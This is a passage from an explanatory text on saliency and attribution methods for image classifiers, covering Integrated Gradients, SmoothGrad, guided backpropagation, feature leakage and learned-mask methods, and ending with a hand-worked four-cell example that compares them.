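The attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the small changes along the path add up to the total change. The method therefore divides the score difference among the pixels, as CAM divides the class score among the cells of the last layer. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and using more steps if it doesn't match the difference in scores. They applied the method to softmax probabilities, but the formula works equally well for class scores.

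Sundararajan and colleagues applied a pixel-resolution method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The map for one photograph was concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, with positive values around the lesions' edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. A 7 × 7 grid could not have shown this pattern, but the example is a single selected photograph, and they did not alter the lesions to check their conclusion.

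The drawback of Integrated Gradients is that its map depends on the choice of baseline. A pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the image gets zero, so with a black baseline, the pixels of a black ball get zero even if the classifier relies on them. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the map would partly describe the microscope. A black image and random noise both meet the conditions, but they can give different maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) stresses that any choice of baseline involves assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing.

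Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs either. For the function min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x_1. Another method, Shapley-Shubik, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input half. Both splits add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective.

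The argument for the straight line as the natural path is that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), other paths satisfy all the original axioms except possibly this symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that earlier work had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they use other sets of axioms to characterize integrated gradients uniquely. These results show which principles the straight line satisfies, but they can't show that it is the best way to divide a trained classifier's evidence.

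### Noise and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations: the network may depend on scattered pixels, or its derivatives may fluctuate sharply with changes to the image that are too small to matter. To examine the second, they gradually added a little noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The final image looked identical to the first, and the network classified every image in the series correctly, but the derivatives changed considerably.

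*The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradients at very slightly perturbed copies, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. The average was 0.85 for a standard ResNet-18 on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A cosine of 0.64 corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees, so the second explanation accounts for at least a large part of the effect.

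SmoothGrad averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with new Gaussian noise ε for each copy

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They made these judgements by eye, so the comparison is weak evidence about the maps' faithfulness.

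*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that, if the derivatives keep their signs, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies. The map therefore describes the smoothed classifier rather than the original network. With little noise the two may be close, but at 20% noise the copies are visibly grainy and the network may respond to them quite differently. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range of values, so the average includes gradients at impossible images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the result inherent noise and puts its proportion at up to 12.6%.

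### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) obtained much sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient on only if its input was positive in the forward pass. The paper's method, guided backpropagation, also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive.

Suppose three ReLUs have inputs of 1, 4 and −2 and receive gradients of 2, −3 and 1 from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes on (2, −3, 0), while guided backpropagation also zeroes the negative gradient and passes on (2, 0, 0). *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that, after many layers, a pixel appears on the map only if it has a path to the output on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. Guided backpropagation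 therefore removes much of the clutter, but it also removes the evidence against the class. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that guided backpropagation maps barely depend on the class. They gave the VGG-16 network a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for its top class and several random classes. The plain gradient maps changed greatly from class to class, while the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

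Nie and colleagues' explanation starts from a network with random weights. A filter is active on a patch of the image only if it correlates positively with that patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive weights, so the sum resembles the patch, and the full map resembles the photograph. The plain gradient uses weights of both signs, which largely cancel out and leave noise. They prove this for a random three-layer network with enough filters (on the order of a thousand for small 3 × 3 colour filters). The proof does not directly cover trained networks, but the cat experiment shows the same behaviour in one. Guided backpropagation also fails a test that randomises the network's weights. Its maps are poor evidence of why a network chose one class over another.

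### Do large gradients mark the features a classifier uses?

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. Its procedure, DiffROAR, has four steps.

1. Train a classifier and compute its gradient map for every training and test image.
2. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep the k% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep the k% with the smallest gradients.
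3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means the high-gradient pixels carry more information about the label. A random ranking scores zero on average. The test retrains the network because the original has never seen images with most of their pixels missing and might fail on them for that reason alone.

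For networks with ordinary training, the results ranged from fair to worse than random. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), a small fully connected network scored above zero at every k below 100%. On pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), the same design mostly did no better than a random ranking. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten broad classes from ImageNet, the score was negative for k below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

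Shah and colleagues repeated the test after adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small perturbations chosen to make it misclassify them. The scores were positive on all four datasets and increased with the size of the perturbations. In one adversarially trained network for house numbers, keeping the top 5% of pixels gave an accuracy about 40 points higher than keeping the bottom 5%. When 20% of the pixels were kept, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points with ordinary training and roughly 15 points with adversarial training.

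Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which reflects the original classifier only if both learn the same features. They also point out that the test is uninformative when every pixel carries the same information, and neighbouring pixels in photographs often come close to that. But this redundancy should pull the score towards zero, so it does not explain the negative results.

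### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues tested the assumption on BlockMNIST, a dataset they built so that they would know which part of each image determined its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions.

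The gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the pattern in networks with ordinary training, but only the digit in networks with adversarial training. Shah and colleagues then used ordinary training on a version of the data in which the digit was always at the top, and the maps again highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images as well as where it is in this one, and called this feature leakage.

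Leakage makes sense given what a gradient measures. The network has learned to respond to digit strokes in either block, so adding a faint stroke to the pattern would change the score. The map may correctly show what the score is sensitive to, but an auditor who reads it as showing what the network used would wrongly conclude that the pattern was important.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for simplified data. In each image, the signal appears in one block chosen at random from half of the blocks, and the other half never contain it. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, they show that there is a maximum-margin classifier (the kind of solution that training approaches if it converges) whose gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in the rest. The map therefore shows which blocks matter across the dataset, but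 not which one matters in a particular image. Fong and Vedaldi's objection about linear classifiers is similar, but this network has the capacity to tell the images apart.

The replies to the earlier objections don't remove the leakage. On BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues also found it in Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and even occlusion, which uses no gradients. The occlusion result suggests that covering parts of the pattern changes the class score somewhat, even if it rarely changes the label. If so, the leakage is partly a property of the network, and the maps correctly show it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) takes this view and edits the network to correct the fault. Using a single cleaned example, its method markedly reduced leakage on BlockMNIST while keeping accuracy comparable or better.

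BlockMNIST is much simpler than a photograph, and Shah and colleagues offer leakage only as a possible explanation of the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Why adversarial training changes the maps

One plausible reason is that adversarial training penalises unnecessary sensitivity. An attacker can exploit a faint stroke in the pattern block if it shifts the score, so the network learns to ignore faint strokes there. Shah and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) identifies two main theories of why robust networks have structured gradients. One is that the gradients align with the input image, and the other is that they align with the set of realistic images.

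Recent studies find that the gradients of robust networks differ from those of standard ones. In *The Scissors Effect*, the cosine similarity of robust networks' gradients under tiny perturbations was 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use gradients to reconstruct people's faces from a face classifier, and finds that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, gradients point towards the nearest real image of another class. The map therefore shows what would have to change for the decision to change.

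Stability and recognisable features are weaker evidence that a saliency map is faithful than Shah and colleagues' tests. As they point out, a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable and explains nothing. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps, also addresses stability. More stable maps from such training would still need a separate test of faithfulness.

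Adversarial training also changes the network, so gradient saliency loses one of its original advantages, which was leaving the network alone. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary images. An auditor examining a classifier already in use cannot retrain it this way and treat the new map as an explanation of the old decisions, because the retrained network may rely on different features.

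## Learned masks: which regions change the decision when removed or kept

Learned masks edit the image without changing the classifier. A region matters if removing it changes the decision, or if keeping only that region preserves the decision. These edits are much larger than the changes a gradient describes, so they can reveal evidence where the gradient is zero.

### Occlusion and its blind spot

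The simplest method of this kind is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. A strong response inside the network need not have a large effect on the decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, yet the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel.

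Occlusion tests one window at a time, so it misses regions that affect the decision only when covered together. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs in opposite corners, each filling 10% of the image. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either dog alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so the occlusion map is blank even though the decision depends entirely on the dogs. Trying every combination of windows is infeasible, since a 14 × 14 grid has about 10^59 combinations. Learned-mask methods instead optimize the mask by gradient descent.

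### An explanation as a testable prediction

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to certain inputs. One such rule is that the answer stays the same when the image is rotated. The less often a rule is wrong, the more faithful it is. For a single photograph, the rule predicts the response to edited versions of it, for example that the probability of "robin" will fall sharply if a certain region is blurred. Anyone with access to the classifier can make the edit and check. A class activation map shows the terms that the last layer added up, and a gradient map shows the response to tiny changes, but neither predicts what happens when a whole region is removed.

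Such a rule needs an exact definition of removal. The mask m gives each pixel u a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Removal also needs a fill, the content that takes the place of the removed pixels. With x_0 as the original image and Φ(x_0; m) as the edited one, Fong and Vedaldi consider three fills:

- Constant colour: m(u) x_0(u) + (1 − m(u)) μ_0
- Noise: m(u) x_0(u) + (1 − m(u)) η(u)
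- Blur: Σ_v g_σ(v − u) x_0(v), with σ = σ_0 (1 − m(u))

Here μ_0 is an average colour and η(u) is random Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. In the blur, g_σ is a set of bell-shaped weights of width σ that add up to 1, so each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The width is zero where the mask is 1 and rises to σ_0 = 10 pixels where the mask is 0. Mask values between 0 and 1 partially remove a pixel, so gradient descent can adjust the mask gradually.

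### The deletion and preservation games

There are two ways to search for an informative mask. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class:

minimise over m: λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x_0; m))

The first term is the removed area multiplied by a constant λ, and f_c is the softmax probability of class c. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else is gone:

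minimise over m: λ Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x_0; m))

The deletion and preservation games have different best masks for the two-dog photograph. With area measured as a fraction of the image and λ set to 1, the loss in the deletion game is 0.9 for the intact image, 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 with one dog removed, and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 with both removed, so the best mask removes both dogs. In the preservation game, the loss is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 with one dog kept and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 with both kept, so the best mask keeps only one.

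Deletion therefore finds a region that must be at least partly visible for the classifier to recognise the class, while preservation finds a region that is enough by itself. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call these the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region, and show both for a photograph of several seals. The sufficient region is tiny and contains parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier's confidence is over 90%. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence from every seal.

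An auditor who uses only one kind of mask can miss a region the classifier relies on. If a classifier can recognise a disease from either the tumour or a hospital tag, a preservation mask may keep only the tumour, which looks reassuring, while a deletion mask has to cover both. If the classifier needs the tumour and the tag together, removing either one is enough to stop it from recognising the disease, so a deletion mask may cover only one, while a preservation mask has to keep both.

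### Why the plain optimisation finds artefacts

Minimising these formulas as written often gives useless masks. Fong and Vedaldi show a photograph of a cup that GoogLeNet classified correctly with high confidence. They optimised a mask to lower the probabilities of the top five classes, using all three fills together. The mask drew structured swirls along the rim but didn't remove the cup, and the network no longer recognised the image. In another photograph, a mask with a constant fill left a pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky.

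Small patterns that almost never occur in photographs can drastically change a neural network's output. For a 224 × 224 image, a mask with one value per pixel has 50,176 adjustable numbers, which is enough to draw such patterns, and a few faint marks incur a smaller area penalty than removing a cup. The resulting mask is a valid solution to the optimisation problem because it does lower the probability. But it reveals a weakness to contrived inputs, and the auditor wanted to know what the network relies on in ordinary ones.

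In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) saw more artefacts in deletion masks than in preservation masks, especially with a plain average-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is easier to satisfy. A pattern can lower the probability of one ImageNet class by raising that of any of the other 999, whereas preservation requires support for one particular class.

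Fong and Vedaldi counter artefacts in three ways. They optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it, which leaves too few adjustable numbers for fine patterns. They add a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. And they shift the image against the mask by a few random pixels at every step, so a pattern that works only in one exact position no longer pays off. The deletion game becomes

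minimise over m: λ_1 Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ_2 Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x_0 shifted by τ; M))]

where M is the enlarged mask, ∇m(u) is the change in the mask around u, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ. The standard procedure for GoogLeNet is as follows.

1. Create a 28 × 28 mask, which has 784 adjustable numbers. Start with the smallest centred circle whose removal suppresses the class by 99% of what blurring the whole image would achieve.
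2. Enlarge the mask eightfold to 224 × 224 and smooth it.
3. Shift by 0 to 3 pixels at random, blur the image where the mask is low, and run the classifier.
4. Backpropagate to the 784 mask values and adjust them to lower the objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 steps, with λ_1 = 10⁻⁴, λ_2 = 10⁻² and β = 3.

Starting with the circular mask probably helps the optimisation find regions that affect the decision jointly. When the two-dog image is nearly intact, fading one dog slightly doesn't change the class score, so the gradient doesn't show that removing both dogs would lower it. If the starting mask already suppresses the class score, the optimisation can restore the regions that make no difference to it.

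To check that the masks did not depend on the blur used to find them, Fong and Vedaldi simplified them into hard-edged regions and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet images with all three fills. The class probability fell quickly under each fill, including the two not used in the optimisation. Artefacts tuned to one exact mask would be unlikely to have this effect after both the mask and the fill had changed.

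However, Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to give clear maps for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on area and roughness. This matters to an auditor because a shortcut such as a metal token on an X-ray can be very small.

### The spoon in the chocolate sauce

One of Fong and Vedaldi's examples is a photograph that the classifier labels "chocolate sauce". It shows a jar full of sauce and a plate with a spoon. The learned mask marked the spoon, although the jar seems the more obvious evidence. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did.

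They suggest that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, and say this appears to be true of the images they examined. If so, the classifier would have learned a misleading association from its training data. The direct edit is good evidence that the spoon matters more than the jar in this photograph. The evidence for the training-data explanation is weaker, because they looked at only some of the images and did not retrain the classifier on a more balanced set.

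The same kind of check can decide between two conflicting heat maps. For a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered it substantially. This does not prove that every learned mask is right, but it shows that when a map predicts which regions affect the decision, an auditor can test it in a few seconds and may find that it is wrong.

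Dense masks also allow tests across many images. Fong and Vedaldi had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so they compared mask values around annotated eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs. Eyes mattered more on average in all 76 animal classes, but the ratio of the average mask values was 3.82 for tigers and only 1.07 for bison.

### Fixing the area instead of penalising it

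The constant λ has no natural value. In the two-dog example, raising it from 1 to 5 increases the objective for removing both dogs to 1.1, while the objective for leaving the image intact stays at 0.9. The best deletion mask now removes nothing, although neither the photograph nor the classifier has changed. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) makes this criticism of the earlier method. The earlier objective adds a class response, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them.

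Their alternative is to fix the area at a fraction a of the image and search only among smooth masks of that size:

m_a = the mask of area a that maximises S_c(Φ(x_0; m))

S_c is the class score, which replaces the softmax probability used in the earlier method. The search is then repeated for several mask areas. The extremal perturbation is the mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, usually the score of the intact image.

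To enforce the area constraint, the program sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with the list that a perfect mask of the right size would give. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, that list is eight zeros followed by two ones. A heavy penalty on the difference pushes the mask towards the right size and towards values of 0 and 1. This penalty also has a weight, but it hardly affects the resulting mask as long as it is large enough.

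If the search succeeds, an extremal mask shows that no smaller smooth mask keeps the score as high, which is a much stronger claim than an ordinary heat map supports. But gradient descent may miss a better mask, and Fong and colleagues tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. The "smallest" mask is therefore the smallest that gradient descent found in 1,600 steps at each of those areas.

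Varying the area also shows the order in which parts become important. Masks limited to 5% of the image kept the fretboard of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant, and larger masks kept more of each object. For a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining 85% had been lowering the score. Removing the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image.

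Fong and colleagues also tested whether keeping more of the image always raised the score, up to the area at which the score matched that of the intact image. It did for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The test is lenient because it uses so few areas per image, but the result suggests that evidence usually accumulates steadily as more of the object appears.

### Networks that produce masks in one pass

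Hundreds of optimisation steps per image are too slow for video or for auditing a large collection. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network, the masker, which takes an image and a class and outputs a mask in one pass. It processes more than 100 images per second. Training minimises the average of a single objective over many images:

L(M) = λ_1 TV(M) + λ_2 A(M) − log p_c(M kept) + λ_3 p_c(M removed)^λ_4

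TV(M) measures the mask's roughness, and A(M) is its average value. The last two terms combine the games, so the classifier should recognise the class from the kept region but not once that region is removed. The program filled removed areas with a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, to stop the masker from adapting to one fill.

Dabkowski and Gal also argue that sharing one masker across images makes artefacts less likely, since a pattern has to work for many photographs. They say masks optimised for a single image "overfit" to it and fail to capture the classifier's general behaviour.

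That argument also exposes a weakness, because an auditor often wants to know about a single decision. When a masker is trained on 250,000 images, marking a cue that decides only a handful of them barely lowers its objective. Finding the main object lowers it considerably, because in most photographs that is also where most of the evidence lies. The masker may therefore just learn to find the main object, and mark the cow even in the rare photograph that the classifier recognised by its pasture.

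When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class during training, their masker ignored the class input and masked the dominant object in every image. They fixed this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and rewarding a blank mask in those cases. The masker then has to detect whether the requested object is present, but not what the classifier uses to recognise it.

Other details of the design strengthen the worry. The masker's first half was a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, and after training the masker produces its maps without using the classifier. However, Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masker for each of three classifiers, and the masks for AlexNet, the weakest, were larger than the others, so the maps do depend on the classifier to some extent. They also obtained clear masks on the small images of CIFAR-10 with a masker that started from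 random weights, so prior training on objects is not essential. But a masker can also learn to find objects from scratch, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that theirs may have biases of its own.

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, gave up the link to one classifier. They start with a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A faithful map for either classifier would mark only the half it used. Żołna and colleagues wanted a map that marks both, so they kept training the classifier on masked images while training the masker. Whenever the masker hid one cue, the classifier could learn to use another, and the masker had to hide that too. The final map shows all the evidence that any classifier could use, which is useful to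 a radiologist looking for signs of disease, but it cannot show which signs a particular hospital's classifier depends on.

Phang and colleagues tested which design choices improve trained maskers, changing one at a time with a ResNet-50 classifier. Three clearly helped: using the deletion and preservation objectives together, giving the masker the classifier's later layers as input, and continuing to train the classifier. For deletion, making the classifier maximally uncertain worked better than only lowering the probability of its class. More elaborate additions, such as strictly black-and-white masks, brought no major improvement. A masker with only two convolutional layers was enough, and ten training images per class gave almost the same results as the full set.

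These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem, because Phang and colleagues chose the best version at each stage by how well its masks located objects. Continuing to train the classifier improves localization for the reason Żołna and colleagues give, but Phang and colleagues warn that the resulting maps may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. An auditor should therefore keep the classifier fixed. Feeding the masker the classifier's own layers does improve on Dabkowski and Gal's design, because the mask can then depend on what the classifier computed for that image.

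### What the classifier does with an unnatural image

All these methods assume that filling in a region removes information and adds none. But Dabkowski and Gal point out that filling a gap with green may suggest grass, which may raise the probability of "giraffe". More generally, a classifier was not trained on photographs with blurred or grey holes. Its output for them may have little to do with how it handles normal photographs, so the probability can drop just because the edited image is unusual.

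*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, to which VGG-19 gave a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random noise lowered the probability to 0.19, while replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. A naive reading of these results is that the background mattered more than the bird.

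The effect can also push predictions in a consistent direction. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", which are reasonable labels for a grid of black squares. With a quarter of the image removed, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original content, even when the removed patches were the least important ones. Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, which explains a prediction by removing regions in many combinations and fitting a simple model to the results. LIME explanations made with eight different fill colours agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

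In medicine, the same bias can lead to a misdiagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a transformer correctly detects a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant patches, with the tumour still in view, changes the model's prediction to "healthy".

Learned masks are less exposed to this problem than these experiments suggest, because a smooth blur has no grid of hard edges. But Dabkowski and Gal point out that blurring barely removes evidence that was already smooth, such as a seashore or a mountain range. A blur-based mask could therefore miss a background that the classifier uses as a shortcut.

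### Filling the gap with something plausible

Chang and colleagues reply to the objection by changing the fill. They use a generative model, a network trained to complete images, to paint plausible content into the gap. In principle, the classifier's output without region r is then an average over everything that could have been there:

p(c | rest) = E[p(c | rest, x_r)], with x_r drawn from p(x_r | rest)

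FIDO learns a probability of removal for each pixel. At every step it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels with a generative model, runs the classifier on the resulting images, and adjusts the probabilities. One image takes about a minute. The maps were more compact and had fewer artefacts than those made by filling in the pixels with blur, noise or average colour.

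Part of the evidence for that last claim is weak. Chang and colleagues used the share of the mask outside the object's bounding box as a proxy for artefacts. But they also praise a map that marks the net around a fish, because the classifier apparently uses the net, and the proxy would count that correct finding as an error. Phang and colleagues found no major gain in localisation from generative fills, even with a fixed classifier.

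A more serious problem is that a plausible fill can restore the evidence the mask removed. If a mask removes a dog's ear, a good generative model paints a new ear, and the probability of "dog" hardly changes. Yi and colleagues, who sample many realistic replacements for each small patch, state that a pixel gets a high value only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its surroundings. The method therefore measures what a region adds to the rest of the image, so a region that the classifier relies on can get a low value because its neighbours make it predictable. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can be only as good as the generative model.

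Blurring an irrelevant region can make it look important because the resulting image is strange. A generative fill can restore an important region, which makes it look irrelevant. If masks learned with both fills mark the same region, neither error is likely to be the reason.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's output instead of changing the fill. They fit linear transformations of the class scores, one for each share of missing patches, so that predictions for the incomplete images match those for the intact images as closely as possible. On one of their three sets of medical images, this cut a measure of the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling with the average colour only cut it to 0.097. The classifier doesn't need retraining, though retraining worked even better on brain scans. Oddly, the correction is fitted to give the answer "tumour" even when the missing patches contained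 the tumour. Because the same transformation is used for every image with a similar share of patches missing, it mostly removes the general drift towards "healthy", but it may also hide some real effects of removing the patches. Sridhar and colleagues tested it with LIME and a similar method, SHAP, rather than with learned masks.

### Masks for transformers

With a vision transformer, a program can avoid the fill by deleting some of the image's patches and running the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were deleted. When the prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the original. This doesn't work for a convolutional network, because its kernels slide over a complete grid.

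Dropping patches does not always remove the bias. When Sridhar and colleagues modified a transformer to ignore missing patches, the bias on the same medical images fell only from 0.170 to 0.150. The resulting mask is also coarse, since the smallest region it can remove is a 16 × 16 patch.

Some recent methods again replace the removed regions with a fill, but choose the fill more carefully. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a mask method developed mainly for language models, includes a trial on one photograph of a dog and a cat. The classifier, ViT-B/16, scored "basenji" at 8.14 and "Siamese cat" at 7.59. The fill was a second image, class-neutral to within 0.01 points of score. Keeping the top 2% of the mask, about four of the 196 patches, was enough to make "basenji" the top class. With a fill this balanced, a small amount of evidence for the dog can decide the result, so the 2% figure does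 not mean that the other patches were irrelevant to the original decision.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, return to the trained masker with AHA, a network that ranks all the pixels by importance and aims for detail finer than a patch. Training removes regions from the top of the ranking downwards and rewards a fast fall in the class probability, then adds them to a blank image in the same order and rewards a fast rise. Sorting normally blocks gradients, because a small change in a value usually leaves the order unchanged, so AHA uses a soft version in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. Training also varies the size and position of the regions at random to discourage artefacts.

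On ViT-B/16, the average class probability during removal was 0.138 for AHA and 0.156 for MDA, which optimises patches separately for every image. Lower is better. AHA took 0.016 seconds per image and MDA took 13.6. Since AHA trains on almost the same measure used to score it, the result is stronger evidence that the training works than that the maps are faithful, though Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on other measures.

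AHA, too, may locate objects rather than show what the classifier used. It builds on a large pretrained vision network, and Schinagl and colleagues present its close fit to object boundaries as a strength, but that fit is evidence of localisation. One of their examples suggests that AHA can reflect the classifier's decision. In a photograph that the classifier wrongly labelled "can opener", AHA marked the bottle caps, a plausible source of the mistake.

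AHA can also adjust its map to a single image with a few gradient steps through the classifier. Three steps took about half a second and lowered the removal score from 0.138 to 0.121. So the one-pass map had missed something about the individual decisions, and recovering it required running the classifier again, as Fong and Vedaldi's method does at every step.

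## One small classifier under all three methods

A classifier with four cells is small enough to work out by hand. In the example below, CAM, gradient saliency and learned masks produce different results for the same decision, although every number is correct.

Each cell has a brightness, on a scale where 0 is black and 0.5 is grey: A = 3, B = 2, C = 0.75 and D = 0.25. The class score adds up one function of brightness over the cells:

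S = Σ g(x), where g(x) = 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) − 4 ReLU(x − 1.5) + 4 ReLU(0.5 − x)

A grey cell adds nothing to the score. A brighter cell adds points, up to a maximum of 4 at a brightness of 1.5 or above. A darker cell also adds points, up to a maximum of 2 when it is black. A rival class has a constant score of 3, and the classifier returns the class with the higher score.

This classifier is a tiny convolutional network. Its three ReLU terms are feature maps with kernels one cell wide, and their weights for the class are 4, −4 and 4. Cell A contributes 4 × 2.5 − 4 × 1.5 = 4 points, B also contributes 4, and C and D contribute 1 each. The class scores 10 against 3, which gives it a softmax probability of 0.999.

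| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Smallest deletion that changes the decision, grey fill | removed | removed | | |
| Smallest region that preserves the decision, grey fill | kept (or B) | kept (or A) | | |

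Gradient saliency shows the size of the gradient, so its map is (0, 0, 4, 4). It marks only the two cells with the lowest CAM values.

### Slope against contribution

A and B supply 8 of the 10 points, but both lie on the flat part of the function, where a small change in brightness doesn't change the score. C and D lie on slopes, so slightly brightening C or darkening D raises the score. CAM shows how many points each cell has supplied, while the gradient shows how fast the score would change if a cell's brightness changed slightly.

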